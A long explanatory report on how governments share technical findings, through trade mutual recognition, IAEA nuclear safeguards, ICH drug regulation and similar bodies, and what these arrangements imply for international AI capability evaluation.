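# International technical findings that governments accept, and what they imply for AI evaluation

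## What does it mean for governments to share a technical finding?

A technical finding is a statement of fact reached by a stated method, such as that a sample of drinking water contains less than ten micrograms of lead per litre. Governments constantly act on such findings, often ones that somebody else produced. Most countries have no inspectors of their own in foreign nuclear plants and rely on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Aviation authorities let airlines fly aircraft that a foreign authority certified first. Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test what the most advanced AI models can do, and some of these institutes now work together on methods that all of them could recognise. Whether one government could rely on another's results depends a good deal on exactly what the other government shares with it.

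### Evidence, findings and decisions

A manufacturer that exports toasters may follow every rule of the importing country, but it still has to prove that it did, as *Trade, Testing and Toasters*, a World Trade Organization staff paper, points out (McDaniels and Karttunen, 2016). Repeating that proof in each new market takes time and money.

To test a toaster, a laboratory technician runs it for a set time and records how hot the casing gets and how much current leaks into the metal parts. Those readings are evidence. An importing authority that accepts them doesn't have to repeat the test, but it still has to compare the readings with its own limits. If the laboratory makes that comparison and certifies that the toaster meets the importing country's standard, it has produced a finding. An authority that accepts the certificate accepts the laboratory's judgement as well as its readings. Whether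 shops may sell the toaster is a separate decision, based partly on the finding and partly on questions a laboratory can't settle, such as how much risk of burns the country will accept.

Governments rarely share decisions. In a 2016 study for the OECD, *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans found only two arrangements under which countries let in each other's goods even where their product rules differ: the European Union's internal market and an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both grew out of unusually deep economic integration, and the EU has a permanent commission and a court to enforce its rules.

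Governments accept each other's evidence and findings more easily. Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's test data, finding or certificate without repeating the work in full. Most commonly, laboratories in the exporting country test goods against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts the results. It keeps its own safety objectives and concedes only that the foreign laboratory is competent and knows the rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 such agreements in 2016.

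Harmonization, unlike mutual recognition, means agreeing on common requirements or methods while each authority still reaches its own decision. Countries can have either without the other. Governments with quite different electrical standards can accept each other's laboratory reports, while those with identical standards can still insist on doing their own tests. Mutual recognition may build on harmonized rules, but it can also rest on the importing country's standards alone, as a guide from APEDA, India's agricultural export authority, explains.

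Signing an agreement does not create the trust it needs to work. The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 covering six sectors. By 2016, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, two of the six worked, and these covered about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected. World trade law also depends on trust. APEC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement for Conformity Assessment of Telecommunications Equipment* (1998) quotes its rule that members must accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied with the foreign procedures. One common way to satisfy them is accreditation, in which a separate body checks that a laboratory is competent.

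### Where nuclear, drug, aviation and climate findings sit

The IAEA, a body that governments share, gathers its own evidence and issues a yearly safeguards conclusion on whether a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Governments, acting alone or through the UN Security Council, decide how to respond to an unfavorable conclusion, including whether to impose sanctions.

Through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), drug regulators agree on what evidence a company must supply with an application, so that much the same file can serve in many countries. Each regulator then reviews the file and reaches its own conclusion. The ICH can work as intended even when two regulators review the same trials and disagree about the drug.

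Aviation agreements let one authority build on another's certificate. The authority responsible for the manufacturer certifies that a design meets the airworthiness requirements. An importing authority then starts from that certificate and does its own review, called validation, instead of repeating the whole assessment. Of the four arrangements, this comes closest to sharing a decision, because a certificate is both a finding about a design and a legal permission. However, the importing authority can still refuse to approve the design.

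The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists write the assessment, and government delegates approve the wording of its summary. Governments have therefore endorsed the findings before anyone asks them to act, though the summary does not oblige them to cut emissions.

People have proposed one or another of these bodies as a model for AI since at least 2023. Microsoft commissioned expert chapters on several of them for *Global Governance* (2024) and concluded that working out which of their functions AI needs matters more than picking the best institution to imitate. That seems right, and it is why where each arrangement falls on the scale from evidence to decision matters more than how well known it is. A government does not need an international inspectorate to get comparable test data, and a shared file format would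 be little help if it wanted someone to check on a rival's laboratories.

### The institutes and their Network

A national AI safety or security institute is a publicly funded technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models for its government. TIME reported that Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at an AI safety summit in the UK. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), sorted the institutes' work into research, testing (including tests of models before release) and guidance for the public and private sectors.

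Most of these institutes have little power to give orders. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute with a purely non-regulatory mandate. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that interest groups there expect developers to cooperate more readily with a body that is clearly distinct from the regulators. The German debate has settled on roughly the distinction between finding and decision. The institute evaluates models so that the federal government can make informed choices about their risks, and other authorities handle enforcement.

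Ten of these bodies form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and described themselves as technical organisations in their *Mission statement* (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part both directly and through the EU. Unlike most members, the EU's representative, the AI Office, also enforces a law, the AI Act. China, India and Germany are not members, though Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that its institute is meant to join.

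The group changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. In the press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. The British institute had already dropped "safety" from its own name that February, when it became the AI Security Institute. Governments can arguably agree more easily on a body that measures AI systems than on one that judges their safety, because someone has to decide what counts as safe enough.

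### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, usually scored on a set of tasks. The Network explained how to run the simpler kinds in its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators first decide what to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and choose relevant tasks. They then write a protocol, which sets out the full procedure for the test, including which tasks to use, how to word the instructions, how to query the model and how to score its output. A computer scores the output, often using another AI model, and the evaluators check a sample of that model's scores against human judgement.

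The results depend on how much effort evaluators put into elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and tuning they use to bring out a model's best performance. A model may fail a task because the instructions were ambiguous, because it refused a request that looked dangerous, or because the settings gave it too little room to reason, and a careless tester will record these failures as inability. The Network adds that elicitation need not always aim for maximum performance. Someone who wants to know how a model will perform in ordinary office use should match the elicitation to that use.

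Effort can also push the score too high. If evaluators keep rewording a prompt until the model does well on certain questions, and then report the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects their persistence. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets. Evaluators explore with perhaps two to five tasks, tune on a larger set, typically 70 to 80% of the total, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% unseen until the final run.

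The conditions of a test also affect its score. Suppose a model has an independent 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt. An evaluator who allows one attempt should expect success 30% of the time. One who allows five, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, should expect success about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Neither evaluator has made an error, but a reader who sees only the two percentages would think they had tested different models. The amount of reasoning the evaluators allow, the company whose servers run the model, and whether the model's safeguards are on can also change the score. The Network asks evaluators to record all these conditions. Its members had earlier agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, as the British institute reported in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

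### What a shared AI finding might state

Single institutes already publish roughly the kind of finding that governments could share. In April 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, on cyber-security tasks. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) reported that Mythos succeeded almost three quarters of the time on tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute is not a regulator, despite the headline. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, quoted the institute's statement that some of what the model did would take professionals days.

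A finding that other governments can rely on would state the model, the conditions, the score and the human comparison in one sentence. Here is an invented example about AI research, where a task might be to make a training program run faster: "Model M, in the version on sale on 1 March, with a code editor but no internet access, one attempt per task and a budget of $100 per attempt, completed 60% of 50 AI research tasks that each take a skilled researcher about eight hours." Anybody with access to the model and the tasks could check it. The finding also needs a margin of error. If the 50 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), gives about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 tasks, it gives about 7.

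That sentence is the finding, and the transcripts and scores behind it are the evidence. The finding leaves open whether 60% is alarming. Two governments could both accept the number, yet one might respond by demanding better security at the developer and the other by buying the model for its own laboratories. The same test can also serve different users. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use such tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, while other organisations use them to see which jobs it could automate.

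So far the Network has mostly worked on the easier part of harmonization. Its guide leaves out the interpretation of results, which is the step from evidence to finding. It also leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model works through a long task with tools. The research tasks in the invented example would be of this kind. The UK institute wrote in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members intend to turn to agents next, and they have already run some joint tests of them.

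### Why rely on another government's answer?

Governments usually share technical findings to save effort, as they do with toasters. Few people can do this work well, and if ten institutes each build the same test, most of that work is duplicated. Sharing also helps developers, since CSIS warned that proving a product safe by ten metrics for ten jurisdictions could become prohibitively expensive. CSIS also hoped for what it called a common measuring stick. Governments that tolerate different levels of risk could then each set their own limit, and debate that limit without first arguing about the measurement.

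Without a foreign result, though, many governments would have no independent result at all, because they have no testing institute or theirs cannot get the model. They can rely on either another government's findings or the developer's. Even Britain's access to models has proved fragile. In October 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times) reported that the US government had dropped a request that American developers withhold new models from British testers before release.

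A government cannot easily ignore the matter, because a model that one country tests and releases may be in use everywhere else the same day. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published in November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Two months earlier, the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, had asked for common standards and for access to trusted evaluation in every region of the world. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Four of those five are members of the Network, so the call for trusted evaluation came largely from countries that would receive the results.

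A difficulty for AI evaluations is that the countries best placed to run them have interests of their own. CSIS recommended the Network to American readers partly as a way to extend US leadership, arguing that its practices would mostly affect US companies. A minister in Kenya or Australia could take the same argument as a reason to ask who chose the test tasks.

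## How does the IAEA decide that nuclear material has not been diverted?

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that nobody used it to make weapons. The governments that read its yearly safeguards conclusions include rivals such as India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Russia, so at least one always has a reason to doubt them. The IAEA therefore relies heavily on checks that can work even when the inspected state is lying, which is part of its appeal to people who propose an "IAEA for AI".

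The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion broadly. It includes taking nuclear material out of peaceful activities to make a nuclear explosive or "for purposes unknown", so inspectors can conclude that material was diverted without finding a bomb or a plan for one.

### What the state promises and declares

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each must also sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, the IAEA counted 182 states with such an agreement in force in 2024. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and have agreements that cover only particular items and facilities. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers voluntarily open some of their facilities to safeguards.

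The state then sends the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, along with design information for each facility, and later reports every change in its stocks. Under current rules, it must send the first design information for a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule let it wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived, which left inspectors little time to plan.

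IAEA staff can check some of these reports without leaving Vienna. They match the exports one country reports against the imports another reports, and send states the results twice a year. To hide a shipment, a government would need its trading partner to misreport it too.

### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA judges the size of a discrepancy against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and uranium counts as highly enriched once that share reaches 20%. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the IAEA's figures allow for losses during conversion and manufacture.

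The IAEA also sets timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors must check material to notice a diversion in time. The goals depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The conversion times below assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The IAEA can adjust these traditional goals for individual states.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
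|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

### Balancing the books

Material accounting works much like a stocktake in a warehouse. The operator of a plant periodically measures everything on site and compares the total with what the records imply:

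unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

At a power reactor, the material comes in fuel assemblies that can be counted, so the difference between the amount on record and the amount found should be zero. At plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, the difference is almost never zero, because material sticks to pipes and filters and every weighing and chemical analysis has a small error.

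Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 10,000 kg of uranium, receives 40,000 kg, ships 38,000 kg and measures 11,970 kg at the end. It should have 12,000 kg, so 30 kg is unaccounted for. From long experience, the IAEA expects a measurement error of about 0.3% at such factories, which is a standard deviation of 120 kg for the 40,000 kg that passed through. The IAEA would not treat the 30 kg as significant, because its threshold is two or three standard deviations (240 or 360 kg here), depending on how many false alarms it is willing to investigate.

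This test is sensitive at a fuel factory. Power reactors commonly use uranium that is about 4% uranium-235, so diverting one significant quantity would mean removing nearly 1,900 kg, more than 15 times the standard deviation.

Diversion is much harder to detect at a reprocessing plant, where workers extract plutonium from used fuel. The expected measurement error there is about 1%, so at a plant that extracts 800 kg of plutonium a year, the yearly balance has a standard deviation of about 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If somebody diverted 8 kg over the year, the measured loss would exceed two standard deviations only about 16% of the time. According to the glossary, the chance of detection is low where a plant handles very large amounts. At the most sensitive plants, inspectors may watch key operations continuously instead of relying on the yearly balance.

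A dishonest operator can defeat the stocktake more simply by taking material and leaving the records unchanged. The books will still balance, so only someone who opens the containers and measures their contents can discover the theft.

### How many items must inspectors check?

Measuring every container would take too long, so inspectors check a random sample, and they can calculate how large it has to be. If a store has 60 cans, each holding 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, a thief would have to empty five of them to get 25 kg.

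If inspectors check *n* of the *N* cans, any particular empty can escapes them with probability 1 − n/N. All *d* empty cans escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. The inspectors decide what chance of missing the theft they will accept, which they call β, and solve for *n*:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With N = 60, d = 5 and β = 0.1, the basic formula in the IAEA's glossary gives 60 × (1 − 0.1^(1/5)) = 22.1, so the inspectors must check 23 cans. The formula is an approximation and is slightly conservative here. The exact chance that a sample of 23 misses all five empty cans is about 8%, below the 10% the inspectors allowed.

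Inspectors have to check many more cans to raise the probability of detecting a diversion. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, which in this store would mean checking 3, 8 and 23 cans. It doesn't need 90% everywhere, because a state that plans to divert material has to consider the risk of being caught at each step.

The formula assumes that an inspector who opens a tampered can will recognise it. An empty can is easy to recognise, but a thief could instead take a little from many cans. If he took 1 kg from each of 25 cans, a sample of six would probably include at least one of them, but the inspectors' instruments would have to detect a 20% shortfall. If he spread the theft over all 60 cans, each would lose only about 8%. Inspectors therefore split the sample. They take a quick radiation measurement of many items and check a few items more precisely,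 for example by weighing the contents and sending some to a laboratory.

### Inspectors, seals and dust

Between inspectors' visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

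The IAEA usually gives a state notice of a routine inspection, at least 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% and at least a week for others, though it may make some visits unannounced. It can also inspect two plants at the same time, so that the state can't cover a shortage at one with material from the other. The IAEA needs the state's agreement before it can assign an inspector there.

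Inspectors also collect dust by wiping a cloth over surfaces in and around a building. They send it for analysis because nuclear work scatters particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across that are very hard to clean up completely. Analysts can pick out single particles and measure their isotopes, rather than grinding up the whole sample and getting only an average. This lets them detect a few grains of highly enriched uranium even among thousands of ordinary particles.

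The IAEA analyses samples at its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, and also uses a network of national laboratories in countries that include the United States, Russia, France and Japan, so that governments don't have to trust the IAEA's laboratories alone. Staff remove the name of the inspected country before they send out a sample, and generally have more than one laboratory analyse it. They also include quality-control samples whose contents they already know. A laboratory that wanted to help or harm a particular country wouldn't know which sample to falsify, and careless mistakes would show up in its results for the control samples. Rival governments can accept the same result partly because their own scientists help to produce such results.

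### Iraq and the problem of undeclared material

All these checks start from what the state has declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear site at Tuwaitha and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to build a bomb, and was building equipment to enrich uranium in places it had not declared, including other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give inspectors far wider access. The IAEA's earlier reports on the declared material were accurate, but they had also reassured governments about Iraq.

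The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Part of the programme needed new legal powers, so in 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol that states could add to their agreements. A state that accepts a protocol must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also admit inspectors at short notice to places where it has declared no nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary, and 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had one in force in 2024.

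With these powers, the IAEA could attempt a much stronger statement, called a broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities, including any the state never declared. It drew the first one in 1999. To draw one, its staff must find no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Finding no indication is weaker than proving absence, a difficulty that AI testers also face. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the IAEA looked and whether a hidden programme would probably have left traces.

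### Looking at the state as a whole

To decide where to look, the IAEA assigns each state a group of staff who work out how that state could obtain enough material for a weapon. They call each possible route an acquisition path. One path might be to divert used fuel from a declared reactor, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at an undeclared site. The analysis covers the state's technical ability but not its government's possible intentions.

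The group estimates how long each path would take. Paths of two years or less count as near-term, and the IAEA puts the most effort into short paths and those that involve the most sensitive material. The group then sets a target for detecting each step and chooses inspections and other checks to meet it. To detect a secret plant, for instance, staff may combine visits under the Additional Protocol with satellite images and other information that they analyse in Vienna. Several levels of managers and a committee review the plan before the head of the safeguards department approves it.

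Russia led a group of governments that objected when the IAEA set out this approach in detail between 2012 and 2014. The critics argued that the secretariat, the IAEA's permanent staff, was widening its own role without asking the member states. They feared that politics would influence judgements about a whole country, especially where staff used intelligence from other governments. They also asked why some states should face more inspections than others that had signed the same agreement.

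The IAEA's older method based inspections on the type of plant and the amount of material. It assumed that any state might have a hidden workshop ready to turn diverted material into a weapon. This treated countries alike but gave inspectors no reason to concentrate on the places where diversion was most plausible.

In reply, the IAEA limited its staff to considering six factors, including the type of agreement, the country's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. It told the Board in 2014 that the approach gave it no new rights and placed no new obligations on states. It has since standardised the analysis. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including Russia, Brazil and the United States, helped to define a model secret plant, with fixed estimates of how long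 it would take to process one significant quantity. By mid-2025 staff had applied the revised method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits had stayed the same or fallen for almost all of them.

The common estimates answer part of the objection, because they give staff less room to treat a friendly government gently and because Russian experts helped write them. However, the resulting plans are internal documents. A government that suspects it is being singled out can't compare its plan with its neighbour's, so it has to accept the IAEA's assurance that the method gives reproducible results.

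### The yearly statement

Each year the secretariat brings its conclusions together in the Safeguards Implementation Report. The Board considers it and agrees to publish part of it, the Safeguards Statement. The conclusions come in grades, and a state's grade depends heavily on what it has allowed the IAEA to check. These are the IAEA's counts for 2024:

| Type of state | Conclusion for 2024 | States |
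|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities (the broader conclusion) | 75 |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 61 |
| Comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 |
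| India, Israel and Pakistan | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Recognised nuclear powers | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow | 5 |
| Comprehensive agreement with an old small quantities protocol | None | 15 |

The 15 states in the last row had little or no nuclear material, and nobody had accused them of anything. They still had an old form of simplified agreement, which excused them from sending an initial report and suspended the IAEA's right to inspect. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a better text. The IAEA eventually stopped drawing conclusions for states that kept the old one, because it had no means of checking them. It also drew no conclusion for three other members of the treaty, which had no comprehensive agreement in force.

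For 2025, the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, while its evaluation of another 63 with an Additional Protocol continued, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion. The war with Russia kept inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared, but they found no sign of a proliferation problem, and the IAEA did draw a lesser conclusion. For Iran, the IAEA could reach no conclusion on material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

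Withholding a conclusion is inconvenient, but it makes the IAEA's other conclusions more believable. If the agency approved every state every year, regardless of what its inspectors had managed to see, governments would learn nothing from its approval.

### Iraq again, in 2003

The IAEA also had a negative finding severely tested in Iraq. Its inspectors returned there in late 2002 under a new Security Council resolution, while the US government argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 7 March 2003, IAEA director general Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of such rebuilding. He also reported that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that aluminium tubes which American officials had linked to enrichment were probably for something else.

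The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which they sent to search the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that the group had found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. The IAEA's finding had been correct, even though Iraq had deceived the agency 12 years before the invasion.

That record deserves some weight, but it does not test how well ordinary safeguards work. Inspectors had spent much of the 1990s dismantling Iraq's programme and knew its scientists and factories well, and the Security Council had given them powers that they have almost nowhere else. The episode also shows that a correct finding can have little influence on a government that prefers other evidence or has other reasons to act.

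### Iran: what the staff found and what the Board decided

Two parts of the IAEA can make findings about a state's behaviour. The secretariat measures, analyses and reports. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments, decides whether a state has broken its agreement and whether to report it to the Security Council.

In November 2024 the Board asked the secretariat for a full assessment of Iran, and on 31 May 2025 the secretariat delivered the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The staff had found signs of undeclared nuclear material at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and Iran had not given technically credible explanations for it. They assessed that the places had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The IAEA could not assure governments that Iran's programme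 was entirely peaceful until Iran resolved these questions, which is a much weaker finding than that Iran was building a weapon.

On 12 June 2025, the Board found by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. A delegate could have accepted every measurement in the secretariat's report and still voted no because, for instance, they thought the resolution would wreck negotiations. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether governments believed the laboratory results.

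Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared it terminated on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. By February 2026 Iran had admitted inspectors to each of its undamaged facilities at least once, as PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported, but to none of the bombed ones. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped again. They resumed at the Bushehr power plant in June.

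The most serious gap concerns Iran's highly enriched uranium. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA director general's June report to the Board, estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the 2025 attacks began. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg. A year later, they could no longer give the stockpile's size, composition or location.

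The inspectors' earlier measurements don't help much now. Inspectors can normally rely on an old measurement because seals, cameras and records show that nothing has changed since, which the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge. Once that continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure the material again. The traditional goal is to check this kind of material every month, and the IAEA (2026) warned the Board that the longer its inspectors stayed away, the greater the risk that they could give no assurance at all.

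In January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that, without reports on the bombed facilities and access to check them, it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA then withheld its conclusion for 2025 on the material it had been unable to verify. It also did not conclude that Iran had diverted the uranium, which might have remained under rubble.

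In June 2026, the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to call on Iran to provide full information and access without delay. It kept open the option of reporting Iran to the Security Council.

Inspectors can't settle who is to blame for the gap, because that is a political question. Iran's envoy argued in November that holding his country responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out and accused Iran of stonewalling, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Over the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only Bushehr.

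Satellite images can provide a little information from outside. Early in 2026 IAEA analysts saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium, but they could not tell what the vehicles carried. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but the IAEA cancelled its first visit when the bombing began. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA acknowledged that it did not know exactly where the plant was. By November Iran had still not let anyone inspect it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

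## How did drug regulators come to accept the same evidence?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to convince a regulator that the medicine works, that its benefits outweigh its risks and that every batch will match the last. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the EU, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses most new drugs and the European Commission approves them on its advice. Both agencies rely mostly on trials that the company runs or pays for, and the company may earn billions if those trials go well. To accept the same evidence, regulators therefore have to agree on what the company must test, and they need some reason to believe the results.

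### Three dossiers for one drug

Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Governments responded with much stricter drug laws, but each wrote its own.

By the 1980s, meeting each regulator's separate requirements had become expensive. To find out how long a drug keeps, a technician stores samples at a fixed temperature and humidity for months and measures how much of the drug breaks down. Europe, Japan and the United States had different expectations for these stability studies, so companies ran several on the same product. ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021) describes this as the most urgent problem the organisation's founders faced. The rules for testing whether a drug harms fertility or unborn young also differed, so companies dosed extra animals to answer much the same question. Japanese regulators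 often wanted trials in Japanese patients as well. Companies then had to arrange their results into a separate dossier for each market.

In April 1990, regulators and drug companies from the three regions set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, lists six founding members: three regulators (the FDA, the European Commission and Japan's health ministry) and the drug industry's trade association in each region. Regulators from many other countries, such as China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, have since joined. By November 2025 the ICH had 25 members and 41 observers, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*.

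Some duplication had a scientific reason. People in different countries may respond differently to a drug because of their genes, diet or medical care. Under a 1998 ICH guideline, a company can often avoid repeating the large trials by running a small "bridging" study to check whether the foreign results hold for the new population.

### From concept paper to national rule

Each year, the members and observers that make up the ICH Assembly propose topics, and the Assembly chooses among them. A small group then writes a concept paper, ideally within two months, that describes the problem and what a guideline should settle. The group may add a business plan setting out the costs and benefits. After that, an expert working group takes the topic through five steps.

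| Step | What happens | Part played by industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts write a technical document and the topic leaders sign it | Helps to write and sign it |
| 2a | All members confirm that they agree on the document | Has to agree |
| 2b | Regulators adopt the document as a draft guideline | None |
| 3 | Each regulator consults the public, and the experts revise the draft | Comments and helps to revise |
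| 4 | Regulators adopt the final guideline | No vote |
| 5 | Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home | Reports on how well regulators apply it |

Industry has most of its influence early, when the experts are working out the details. A company scientist can lead a working group, as one did during the revision of the guideline on cancer tests. Since 2015 each group has also had a chair from a regulator, who keeps it to its agreed objectives and timetable. The Assembly tries to decide by consensus, and if that fails, only regulators vote. In 2012 the ICH gave regulators the final say on adopting guidelines.

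Adopting a guideline does not make it law. The FDA, for example, publishes ICH guidelines as recommendations that bind neither the agency nor companies, and a company may use another method that satisfies American law. A regulator can also publish a guideline word for word and then ask for extra studies when it reviews a drug.

The ICH expects a regulator that wants to join to have already implemented the guidelines on stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and clinical trials, and to plan to implement five more within five years. It has also hired an outside research centre to ask regulators and about 30 companies how faithfully each authority applies the guidelines. Companies are well placed to notice when a regulator demands more than the guidelines require, because they have to meet the demand. The ICH reports that the regulators' and companies' answers mostly agreed.

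### One file in five parts

In 2000 the ICH agreed on the Common Technical Document, a standard layout for an application to sell a drug. It has five parts:

1. Forms and proposed labels, which still differ by region.
2. Summaries of everything that follows.
3. Quality, meaning what the drug contains, how the company makes it and how long it keeps.
4. Reports of laboratory and animal studies.
5. Reports of studies in people.

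Reviewers in Tokyo and Washington can therefore find the same table in the same section. Regulators in all ICH regions accept an electronic version, according to the FDA. The ICH is revising the quality part and released a draft in 2025, according to RAPS, a professional association for people who work on drug regulation.

The layout does not make the evidence good, because a company could fill in every section correctly with results from a badly designed trial. Other guidelines cover what companies should test and how.

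### Rewriting the rules for clinical trials

Good clinical practice, or E6, is probably the best known of these ICH guidelines. It requires an independent committee to review the ethics of a trial and participants to give informed consent. The sponsor, usually a drug company, must monitor the hospitals that run the trial. Everyone must keep records that let an inspector trace a figure in the application back to a patient's file. According to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, the guideline gives regulators a common framework so that they can accept the same trial results.

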